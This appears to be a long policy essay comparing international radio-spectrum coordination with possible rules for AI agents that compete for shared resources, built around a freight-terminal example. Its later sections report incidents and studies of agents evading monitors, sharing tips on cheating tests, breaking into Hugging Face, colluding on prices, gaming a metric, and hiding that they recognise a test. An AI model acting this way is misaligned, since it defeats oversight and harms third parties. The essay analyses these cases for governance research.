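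The two links can still get stuck at a rate of 0.99 each. If both are spreading their signals across the whole band and one retreats to half of it, the other still interferes there, and the rate of the link that retreated drops to 0.79, so neither gains by moving first. But once they have split the band, neither gains by spreading again, so a common standard that assigns each link a half would be enough.

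The problem is harder when the links disturb each other less. Suppose each receiver hears the rival at a quarter of the strength of its own signal. The same formula then gives these rates:

| | First link | Second link |
|---|---|---|
| Both spread | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| They split the band | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Only the first link cheats | 4.14 | 1.74 |

*Bits a second per hertz*

A link that cheats does best by moving three-eighths of its power into the other link's half of the band. It gains 0.31, and the other link loses 2.09. The other link's best reply is to spread its power too, which leaves both at 2.28. Etkin and colleagues prove that, in a single round with these signal strengths, the only stable outcome is for both links to spread their power.

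Repeated play helps radio links cooperate, as it helps governments, because a victim of interference can threaten to spread its power across the whole band from then on. With these rates, a discount factor of 0.17 is enough to sustain cooperation if the victim always detects a violation, and 0.67 is enough if it detects one in ten. A radio receiver detects a drop in its own rate almost immediately, whereas a freight firm sees only a slow terminal and cannot tell which competitor to punish. The threat is also weaker against an agent that a firm uses for a single holiday week, because there are few later interactions in which to punish it.

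Threats work badly between unequal parties. A powerful system may do well even when everyone spreads, so a weak neighbour has no way to hurt it. Etkin and colleagues found that in very lopsided cases, with a signal ten times the noise, one system could lose up to half of its fair rate. The Kenyan firm would be the weak neighbour if its competitors could afford far more requests.

Systems can also lie about how much interference they receive. Etkin and colleagues suggest a test. If a receiver reports a strong signal from a rival, the rival sends it a message at the highest data rate that a signal of that strength could carry. A receiver that exaggerated cannot decode the message, so it cannot repeat it back. This test catches only exaggeration, so they add others, including one that checks whether all the reported signal strengths are consistent with a possible arrangement of the transmitters.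 There is no similar remote test for a firm's claim that its containers hold medicines.

### DARPA's contest between intelligent radios

From 2016 to 2019, DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a contest to see whether radios could divide spectrum among themselves better than people could by allocating it in advance. Thirty teams from five countries entered. *Overview of the Colosseum* (Coleman, McKeever and colleagues, 2019) describes the test bed, a room of 128 software-controlled radios connected through an emulator that simulated distance, buildings and movement. In later matches, five teams with ten radios each competed to deliver video, email and other traffic while avoiding interference with existing users such as radars. One radio per team negotiated with the other teams over a separate wired link, in a common message format.

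*Jammers, wildfires and malls* (Hill, 2018) describes the most informative test, held at the second annual event. Each team's radios first used a fixed 5 MHz assignment to set a baseline. The organisers then removed the boundaries. To win, a team had to beat its own baseline and let the four other teams in the match beat theirs. Each team had five attempts, and six teams succeeded.

The scoring in 2019 also rewarded restraint, at least at first. Embedded Intelligence Research's *Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (2020), the third-place team's report, explains that in each second of a match, teams kept their own scores only if all five were above a threshold. Otherwise, every team received the lowest score. Suppose the threshold is 50 and the teams score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 20. All of them get 20. If the leader gives up some spectrum, so that its own score falls to 75 and the last team's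 rises to 55, the leader gets 75.

The third-placed team's radios checked the other teams' reported scores every second. They used less spectrum when the weakest team was well below the threshold and more when it recovered. In one match with 20 MHz available, they switched between using 7 MHz and 17 MHz. A rival could presumably have gained spectrum by reporting a falsely low score.

Jameel, Mohamed and colleagues, who also competed, thought that no team could win just by being greedy (*Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction using a DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge*, 2020). That was true of ordinary matches. In the final round, the radios and message format stayed the same, but the organisers changed what they rewarded by ranking the teams within each match. A team that jammed everybody would at worst tie with them, so aggression became much more attractive. Embedded Intelligence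 Research blamed its third place mainly on realising too late how aggressive the others would be.

DARPA (2019) reported that GatorWings, a University of Florida team, won the $2 million first prize by one point, and concluded that collaborating radios could beat fixed, human-made assignments. RCR Wireless' *DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* reported that competitors fitted 3.5 times as many signals into the spectrum as fixed or coarse sharing allows. These are good results, but the teams achieved them in an emulator, where a referee measured all the traffic and could withhold the prize.

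### AI agents behind fixed limits

Nguyen, Gemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic RDZ*, tested AI agents as spectrum managers in a zone where experimental transmitters may depart from the usual rules if they protect existing users. The agents, which run on Claude Sonnet 5, study the measurements, work out what has gone wrong and suggest a remedy, but they cannot carry it out directly. A fixed program, the policy gate, calculates the remedy's effects and blocks it if the interference would exceed the limit. A second fixed program checks the interference every tenth of a second and can cut off the offending frequencies without waiting for the agents.

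Nguyen and colleagues measured emissions from real 5G equipment, but calculated their effect on a hypothetical satellite receiver. In ten trials, they deliberately raised the interference above the limit. In the trial they describe in detail, it reached 6.75 times the limit, and the agents' remedy reduced it to half the limit. Across all ten trials, the 5G link kept an average of 76% of its useful capacity. The agents took about 74 seconds from detection to a confirmed fix, which is far too long for a safety service. The fast program took well under a millisecond to decide.

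Nguyen and colleagues compared the agents with a system that shuts the experiment down, which keeps 0%. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because the fast program can also block some frequencies and leave the rest running. The test also had only one transmitter and nobody trying to get past the gate. Still, the division of work seems right, because the fixed limits apply even if the agents misread the problem.

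Navaneetha Krishnan and Harinisri (2026), in *From Spectrum Regulation to Computational Enforcement*, simulated a system with time-limited permits that it can suspend. When total interference exceeds a limit, the system suspends permits, starting with the largest contributor's, until the total is acceptable. In most tests, existing users stayed protected in over 99% of scenarios, but this fell to only 90% when a strong transmitter appeared nearby on the same frequencies. The researchers do not claim that their rule is fair or hard to manipulate. At the port, it could easily punish the wrong firm. If the Singaporean firm sends 100 requests a second through ten accounts, each account sends only 10, so the terminal would first suspend an honest firm that sends 30.

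Paz, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Federated Agentic AI for Interference-Aware Adaptive Spectrum Coordination*, left out the separate protective gate. Their agents learned to choose channels by periodically combining their trained models, without sharing raw data. In simulations, they did almost as well as centrally trained agents. But they all shared a learning scheme and the same kind of goal, and competing freight firms would have little reason to accept that arrangement.

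### What the terminal could copy

The terminal could partly reproduce some advantages of the radio and internet rules. Devices could measure the problem by detecting a lost packet, a busy channel or a radar pulse. In the 3.5 GHz band, regulators certify devices before anyone may use them, so the devices can be expected to obey the database. One authority also sets the rules for each band within a country.

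The terminal can measure requests and delays, and it has authority over its own interface. Certification is the weak point because nobody can guarantee that an agent will behave the same way next week. Etkin and colleagues had a similar worry about software-controlled radios, which are hard to certify and easy to alter. The terminal can mostly avoid the problem by putting a fixed limiter, like the policy gate, in front of its interface to refuse excess requests regardless of the agent's goals.

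The terminal could issue short-term permits. Suppose it allows 90 requests a second in total and gives each of the three firms a permit for 30, which it renews every ten seconds. If the Kenyan firm is using only 10, the terminal can lend the unused 20 to the other two firms, who then have 40 each. When the Kenyan firm needs its share back, it waits at most ten seconds. That delay is fine on a quiet day, but the terminal should stop lending just before the holiday, when cancelled slots disappear within half a second. If the fire brigade's agent needs access, the terminal can suspend the other permits immediately. If the terminal's traffic counter fails, it can lower every permit to a cautious level until the counter works again.

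Back-off would help honest agents stay within the terminal's capacity when the terminal has not set exact shares. Suppose the three firms start at 50 requests a second each, halve their rates whenever the terminal refuses requests, and otherwise add one request a second every second. If the terminal can handle 100 requests a second, their total soon moves between about 51 and 102 and averages about 76, leaving a quarter of the capacity unused. Cutting rates by a tenth instead of a half would raise the average to about 97. But the average delay at that load is a third of a second, and a firm that started with a larger share would keep its advantage much longer.

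Waiting times should be partly random, so that copies of one model do not all retry together. If the terminal refuses 300 agents at once and they all retry exactly a second later, it gets all 300 requests again together. Having each agent pick a random moment in the next ten seconds reduces this to about 30 requests a second. The web already has a standard reply for too many requests, code 429, which can include a waiting time. The terminal could lower the limit of any agent that retries before its waiting time ends.

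The terminal could also publish how many requests each firm sends, under a code name if necessary. The firms would then know whether a competitor was cheating, as they must for the threat of retaliation in Etkin and colleagues' model to work. The terminal can respond by reducing the cheat's permit. The firms should not retaliate by flooding the terminal with requests, since this would delay everyone else too.

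Governments would find this kind of monitoring harder. Massingham (2021), in *Automation of the Spectrum, Automation and the Spectrum*, warns that automated spectrum management requires monitoring that may break national laws against intercepting communications, such as Australia's. The terminal is less likely to break such laws because the agents address their requests to it, but it can count only the requests that arrive at its own interface. If the German firm's agent reaches its limit there and turns to a second port, that port would have to detect the problem itself.

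## Where the comparison fails for software that plans, copies itself and deceives

A fixed limiter at the Brazilian terminal works whatever an agent is trying to do. Most of the radio regime is less robust, because it relies on facts about transmitters that may not hold for AI agents. Nobody seems to have published the case for copying the regime as a formal argument, but it would need roughly these premises:

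1. Harm shows up in a shared medium, where outsiders can measure it.
2. A system's effects follow from parameters that its operator declares in advance.
3. A source of interference is one lasting thing, with one state responsible for it.
4. The more the parties communicate, the less harm they do each other.
5. Governments can revise the rules about as fast as the technology changes.

Premise 2 fails outright because a declaration is a poor guide to an agent's conduct, and premise 4 fails outright because agents that communicate can do more harm than agents that don't. Premise 3 fails only for hostile agents, since an honest company can take responsibility for every copy of its agent. Good design could restore premises 1 and 5, at least among deployers who cooperate.

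### Measuring harm from outside

Anyone with a suitable antenna can measure a radio signal without the sender's permission. But an AI agent acts inside somebody's computer, and usually only the host and the deployer have a record of what it did there. Outsiders can measure the harm only if it reaches a public place.

*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents spent about two months in 2026 using DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers, to swap tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. They made more than 15,000 edits, or about 250 a day. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, but the episode became public only in September. Reuters reported that independent researchers had found the edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. The source was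 unusually easy to guess because roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

A larger group of OpenAI agents exchanged messages on the company's internal systems, where no outsider could have found them. During a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards, agents in this group got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised message to 12 May. An internal team noticed some of the activity later that month, but the staff who handled a related outage in July did not realise what it meant. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

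The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise learned from its own systems that its July test had reached outsiders. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving those systems on 28 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

The best reply is that investigators can learn far more from an agent's records, once they have them, than from a radio signal. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how a team from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, spent six days reconstructing how the OpenAI agents had organised themselves. Investigators could read the reasoning that agents had written down before they acted. Radio monitoring can locate a jammer but does not reveal its operator's reasons, and in the dispute over the BBC's broadcasts it did not even settle where the interference came from.

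But the investigators needed OpenAI's permission, whereas a radio regulator can measure a pirate station's signal without the station's cooperation. Nolan reports that the company limited their review to roughly the week of the breach and gave them a few days in its offices. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told the magazine that such groups depend on the company for access and want to stay on good terms with it.

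Aviation offers a way around this. Airliners carry flight recorders, and after a crash official investigators, not the airline, decide what to read. Rules could likewise require deployers and host systems to keep sealed records of agents' actions for, say, six months, which an independent investigator could open after a complaint. Hosts would also need to pool their request counts, because an agent that sends two requests a second to each of 500 ports stays below every port's limit while sending 1,000 a second in all.

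This would restore the premise for most deployers. A hostile deployer would keep no records or forge them, so investigators would have only the hosts' logs and whatever its computer supplier had kept.

### What a declaration predicts

An agent's declaration predicts its effects much less well than a satellite's does, and even the model's name may not identify what is running. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two sets of tests run two months apart on the model named ChatGPT-5. Harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one in the first set, and the ratio was reversed in the second. Different people ran the two sets, which might explain part of the difference, but the results for an older model, ChatGPT-4o, hardly changed.

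*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), which put the same questions to chatbots every day, found a smaller change. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 usually gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2026, but on six of 29 days it gave August 2026. On those six days its comments were about 16% longer, and it gave a score of zero about twice as often. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name. Most of the model's other scores barely changed, so a freight firm might never have noticed the change.

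Deployers can also change an agent's behaviour by accident. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then tested whether it had become more self-interested or more willing to help with harmful requests. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the training advice had been harmful. Without reasoning, the same model got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, and few would think the change worth declaring. Kaplan caused the damage on purpose in small models, so the experiment doesn't show how common it is among commercial agents.

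An agent's behavior depends as much on its situation as on its settings. In the OpenAI incident, the cybersecurity test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI, those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents with solvable tasks mostly had no reason to look for help. The German firm's agent might similarly keep to its declared limits for eleven months, then start looking for ways around them in the week when no slots are left.

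### Agents that can recognise a test

A register could require every agent to pass a test before it operates, as regulators do for some radio equipment. This works only if the agent behaves in the test as it would once deployed. AISI found that, when asked, all the models it tested could reliably tell its test scenarios from real use.

Models also seem to be getting better at recognizing tests while mentioning them less. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's figures for two versions of Claude. When AISI asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of cases in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anthropic acknowledges that its later model Mythos 5 shows significant awareness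 of tests and does not always say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model because it so often remarked that it was being tested.

Examining a model's internal activity has not yet solved the problem. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it classified a question as a test, and to leave the subject out of its written reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal activity, without supplying the symbol's meaning. None could reliably predict when the symbol would appear. Heidari and colleagues had somewhat more success with six other models. Their best readings ranked a test question and an ordinary request correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These readings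 hardly matched what the models wrote about being tested.

It is less clear whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content in Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, which suggests that tests make it look safer than it is. But *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* warns that a model may also comply more readily with a harmful request in a test, because the request seems to have no real consequences. Other researchers have found only small effects in either direction.

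How much this matters depends on how often the agent recognises the test. Suppose an agent exceeds its request limit in 10% of busy hours. If it recognises half of its tests and complies whenever it does, testers will find a violation in 5% of runs, which is easy to spot. If it recognises 99% of them, the rate in tests falls to 0.1%, and testers have a 90% chance of finding no violations in 100 runs.

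Software without AI has also been used to cheat tests. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only then. Researchers had found the higher emissions by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. The terminal can similarly record what each agent does in the holiday rush and compare it with the agent's notice.

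Developers can also try to make a model behave in a test as it does in use by adjusting its internal activity, an option that no regulator has with a foreign transmitter. Hua et al. (2026) did this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, using a model they had trained to write code differently in tests. The result is promising, but the method requires access to the model's internals, which Brazil would have to get from an American or Chinese company. The researchers had also planted the behaviour themselves and knew how to look for it.

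None of this lets anyone predict an agent's conduct from its declaration, so most of the protection still has to come from limits that someone else enforces.

### Copies, helpers and successors

A transmitter that causes interference usually stays the same from day to day, but, as Anthropic points out, anyone running an agent can split it into copies or give it a new purpose at will.

The OpenAI incident shows how hard it can be to say which agent did something. According to Axios, roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents taking the test found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agent that had set up the message board was running out of computing budget, so it handed its work to a new agent with more resources, which then assigned jobs to the others. Stopping the first agent then would have achieved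 very little.

A promise from one copy may not bind the next either. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* discusses research in which language models could identify with a single running instance, a persona, the underlying weights or a whole family of models, and a conversation was enough to change which one. If the Kenyan agent agrees with a copy of the German one to take turns, the German firm might start another copy an hour later that has no record of the deal, so any such agreement would have to bind the firm.

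Delegation makes responsibility harder to trace in another way. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a hacking group that used one instance of Claude to break a spying campaign into harmless-looking pieces and gave the pieces to other instances. Anthropic's monitoring did not catch this at first, because no single piece looked like an attack. Anderson concludes that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group.

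Radio has group effects as well. When strong signals from two stations mix in a faulty amplifier or even a rusty joint, they can produce interference on frequencies that neither station uses. Stations at 150.0 and 150.2 MHz can cause interference at 149.8 and 150.4 MHz while both comply with their licences. Engineers can work out those frequencies with simple arithmetic before either station goes on the air, but there is no such formula for the interference a group of agents might cause.

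### The same mistake at the same moment

Copies of one model often respond to the same situation in the same way. Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, and over half of them chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other. The agents also played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone does badly if they all do. They settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time.

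This matters even when each agent is fairly reliable. Suppose each of the three freight agents has a 1% chance per day of misreading a notice from the terminal and sending requests without limit. If their mistakes are independent, all three will make one on the same day about once in a million days. If all three run on the same model and always misread the same notices, they will all fail together about once every 100 days. The average number of mistakes is the same, but a terminal that can handle only one such agent at a time would rarely fail if the mistakes were independent and would fail several times a year if they were shared.

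Anderson thinks companies underestimate this risk and argues that the AI models monitoring agents should come from different families than the agents do. A terminal could go further and limit the share of its capacity available to any one model, though this would penalize firms for choosing a popular supplier. It would also need to know which model each agent uses, and the name alone may not be enough to tell.

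### Which state answers for a swarm

A satellite constellation also consists of many nearly identical machines, and governments hold one state responsible for it. The same approach would have covered the OpenAI agents. They all belonged to one American company, so once OpenAI had identified itself, Hugging Face knew whom to contact without having to work out which copy had done what. If a deployer is honest, the law can treat the company and everything it runs, including helpers that its agents start, as one source.

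Governments have not agreed on such a rule, and several may claim authority over the same incident. OpenAI is American, but the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from the company about the German-language wiki. Nolan explains that no American law required OpenAI to disclose the episode. The EU's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most severe ones.

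*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office has since started investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked other firms, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers this. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could begin in December and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. Under the radio procedure, European governments would instead have complained to Washington. Investigating the companies directly is probably more effective for now, because they want to keep access to the EU market. Kenya has less leverage and would gain more from a rule that required the United States to answer its complaints.

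The comparison with radio fails for hostile deployers. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder et al.) warns of groups of agents that present thousands of distinct personas, learn from feedback and blend into ordinary conversation. An operator could run a freely downloadable model on rented computers in several countries and register each persona separately, as people already do with accounts. There would then be no obvious company to hold responsible and no state that had agreed to act for the operator. Pirate radio stations also have no state that admits to sponsoring them, but they need an antenna, which police can eventually find.

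### When talking makes things worse

Radio operators can usually avoid interference by telling each other their frequencies and schedules, and doing so rarely harms anyone else. Much of the radio regime exists to get them to communicate. AI agents can use communication for more than avoiding interference, including in ways that leave others worse off.

Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a market where each sold the same product, bought it at the same wholesale price of 10, and tried to maximise its own profit. Buyers go to the cheapest seller, so competition should push the price down almost to 10. The agents with a private channel began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still colluded, using a public list to match each other's prices to the penny.

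The logic is the same as in the repeated game that keeps governments honest about interference. Suppose three sellers share 300 buyers and all charge 14. Each sells to 100 buyers and earns 400 a round. A seller that charges slightly less gets all 300 buyers and earns almost 1,200, but only once, if the others respond by selling at 10 from then on. If δ is again the value of the next round relative to this one, keeping the agreement pays when

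400/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,200

which gives δ ≥ 2/3. With eight sellers, each earns only 150 a round, so δ has to be at least 7/8. More sellers make a cartel harder to sustain, and anything that hides a price cut helps buyers.

Publishing each firm's request rate in an agent register would help the firms at the port catch a cheat, but it would also let the German and Singaporean firms check that the other was keeping to a secret deal to divide the slots. The terminal could reduce the problem by publishing only the total load and checking individual limits itself.

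Communication can also end a conflict on one party's terms. In several episodes of Anthropic's experiment with incompatible tasks, agents running on Mythos 5 agreed to measure how fast the program ran in each of the three languages and keep the fastest version. The agent assigned to Rust reasoned that Rust would probably win. It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour its own side, and reminded itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". The other two agents lost, conceded gracefully and gave up the tasks their users had set.

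A human negotiator might well have done the same, and it is sensible to compare speed. The outcome was also much better than sabotage. But the agents bargained away two users' instructions without asking either user. If those users had been firms in Denmark and Japan, they would have learned of their agents' settlement from the finished program.

In the OpenAI incident, communication between agents helped the harm spread. OpenAI found that agents on separate tasks pooled their work and computing power, which let them do far more than any one could have done alone. They also adopted goals from one another, and some stopped working on their own tasks to help the group. Anderson adds that agents cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue the attack. But the agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the messages changed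 their behaviour.

Honest agents do not always benefit from talking either. Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four others, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar by comparing them. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. In another test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, with the facts needed to choose correctly split among them. Groups running on Mythos 5 found the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

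There is good evidence on the other side. A shared forum might have prevented the flood of requests to Anthropic's job queue. To reach truces over incompatible tasks, as some newer models did more often, the agents also had to discover that their instructions conflicted and that they were not facing enemies.

The premise that communication helps is false as a general rule. Communication helps when the parties share an interest in avoiding waste, but it can hurt when they share an interest in exploiting someone else. Rules could partly separate the two kinds of conversation by restricting what agents may say to each other.

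In a spectrum auction run by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1996 and 1997, some bidders used the last digits of their bids to tell rivals which local market to stay out of. The US Justice Department sued three of them in 1998, and the FCC later made bidders choose from preset amounts. The terminal could similarly limit agents to a fixed form with fields only for a request rate and a time. Anthropic's sellers colluded using only a price list, so this would make collusion harder but not rule it out. Competition authorities would still have to watch the results for signs of collusion, such as two firms never booking slots on the same mornings.

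### Four-year conferences and six-week models

Governments hold a radio conference every four years and mostly settle its agenda at the previous one. A problem that arose just after the 2023 conference might therefore be put on the agenda in 2027 and lead to a new rule in 2031. Rules also take time to apply once agreed, as with Resolution 8, on satellites that stray from their declared orbits, which took effect about a year after the 2023 conference.

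On 13 August 2026, Anthropic described Sonnet 5 as its most recent model. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* records that Sonnet 5.5 had appeared in the company's chat interface by 28 September, 46 days later. About 31 such intervals fit between two radio conferences. This is one company's schedule over one summer, but even a new model every six months would mean eight generations between conferences.

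Behaviour can change a great deal from one generation of models to the next, sometimes for the better. Anthropic ran two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, through a simulated version of an earlier cybersecurity incident. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates the company found concerning. A treaty written around the behaviour of Mythos 5 would soon have been too strict in some respects, like the satellite interference limits that governments last revised in 2000. It might also have failed to cover new kinds of harmful behaviour in later models.

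The radio regime copes with new technology better than its conference schedule suggests, because much of the treaty does not depend on any particular device. The definition of harmful interference has stayed in use through several generations of equipment. The Bureau updates the register continually, and the Board can issue rules of procedure between conferences on how the Bureau should apply the treaty. For agents, a duty to answer complaints or to identify the deployer would not need rewriting when a new model appeared. A limit of 30 requests a second would not need rewriting either, since a request takes up the same capacity whichever model sends it.

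The parts that do depend on models, such as what a test must cover, would have to change much faster. The treaty on safety at sea has a procedure for this. Amendments to most of its technical rules take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the member states, or from states that together have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A government that does nothing accepts the change, whereas under most treaties it would hold the change up. The waiting period is normally at least a year, which is too long for agents, but governments could agree on 60 days for technical rules and let each host change its own request limits overnight.

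## Who could run the coordination

Someone would have to write the rules for agents at the Brazilian port, keep the register and pass on Kenya's complaint. In radio, one organisation does most of this under a treaty. Governments could copy that arrangement for AI agents or recognise each other's national laws. They could also leave most of the work to the operators of host systems, or to courts and markets. Some combination of these options is probably better than any one alone.

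### What current law asks of a deployer

The German freight firm has few legal duties towards the other firms at the port. The EU's AI Act covers deployers based in the EU, and deployers elsewhere if their system's output is used in the EU. Its main duties for deployers of high-risk systems are to follow the supplier's instructions, have a competent person oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone these duties, which would not normally apply to a freight-booking agent anyway. Anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act, but sending a Brazilian terminal too many requests would probably not breach it.

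The Act imposes more duties on companies that develop the most powerful models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that on 2 August Brussels would gain powers to demand access to these models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the EU's AI Office questioned both companies about their agents' hacking after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In the Anthropic case, a model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. If the Commission wins the argument over whether the Act applies, it can address an agent's conduct through the developer. The German firm, which only uses another company's model, would still have no new duty to the Kenyan firm.

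Other governments mostly offer advice. Singapore published a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026, and the Australian government's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) sets out governance tiers for deployments where several agents work together. In the United States, company executives signed an agreement in September. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes it as mainly self-regulation, and Wheeler objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that it lets AI companies define their own oversight.

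### The declarations of November 2026

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November, goes somewhat further. According to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. The signatories also committed to early warnings about serious incidents, but left open whether they need a new mechanism for cooperating on such incidents.

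The Dutch text lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, while *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six states and ten companies. On either count, none of the six countries in the freight example signed. Google and Meta did not sign either, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026), and suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day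 he told the Security Council that governments should build this cooperation through two UN bodies, a scientific panel and a dialogue in which every country has a voice (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

Even if everyone kept these promises, nobody would have to hear the Kenyan firm's complaint. Both initiatives mainly concern powerful models and the companies that build them. They do not specify what a deployer owes to other deployers' agents on a host system abroad, or which state must answer when an agent obstructs them. States have general duties to prevent cross-border harm, as the non-profit Partnership on AI points out, but these duties do not bind companies directly.

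Military agents are another gap. The EU's AI Act excludes systems supplied exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exemptions in other countries.

### A treaty body like the ITU

Under a treaty modelled on those governing radio, the German firm would declare its agent through the German government, which would be responsible for the agent if another government complained.

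In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the lawyer Jianyun Huang takes up a Chinese proposal of July 2025 and argues for a treaty organisation covering civilian AI in general. In Huang's view, separate national laws leave gaps and draw developers to countries with the weakest rules, while equal votes in a treaty body would give poorer countries some leverage. This would help Kenya, which has little leverage of its own. Membership need not be expensive. The ITU, for example, lets its poorest members contribute as little as about 20,000 Swiss francs a year.

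The obvious problem with an international body is speed. The International Atomic Energy Agency, one of Huang's models, began work in 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) also expected such a body to have trouble keeping its standards up to date and getting states to join.

Huang proposes starting with a general convention and adding detailed protocols as states agree on them. Tech Policy Press' *A wakeup call for governance of multiagent AI interactions* suggests the Council of Europe's existing AI treaty as a starting point. Governments protected the ozone layer this way, with a convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. They can vote to tighten the protocol's limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change normally binds every party after six months.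 The same process would be fast enough for reporting duties but not for request limits.

Rival powers may also refuse to let an international body examine their companies. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) warn in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that some states might use monitoring to learn what their rivals' most advanced firms can do. They contrast this with aviation and nuclear power, where the great powers' interests are more closely aligned. Interference complaints should be less sensitive than inspections of AI companies, because a file about truck slots would contain mostly times and request counts, which reveal little about how a model works.

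### Whether the ITU should do it

The ITU already runs a register and a complaints procedure, and nearly every state belongs to it. It has also begun to study agents, and its *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) covers secret collusion, cascading errors and self-copying "agent worms" that spread between applications. Some of its software standards have lasted, such as X.509, which it first published in 1988 and which still defines the certificates that browsers use to check whether a website is genuine.

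The International Telecommunication Union's (ITU) authority over radio would not carry over to software. Outside the Radio Regulations, its technical recommendations are voluntary, and Huang notes that the output of its AI programme is not binding either. Governments would have to negotiate new powers for the ITU.

The ITU's procedures also suit spectrum better than software. A government licenses its radio stations and can speak for them, but it may know nothing about an agent that one of its companies started this morning. Under the radio rules, only Brazil could take the case to the Board, even though the terminal has the logs. Companies can pay to join the ITU's technical work, but that would be of little use to a freight firm with an urgent complaint.

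Many governments and engineers also distrust the ITU on internet matters. At a conference in Dubai in 2012, 89 states signed a revised telecommunications treaty and 55 did not. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, largely because they feared more government control of the internet. The ITU has also had failures in software, such as its 1984 email standard, X.400, which lost out to a simpler one written by internet engineers.

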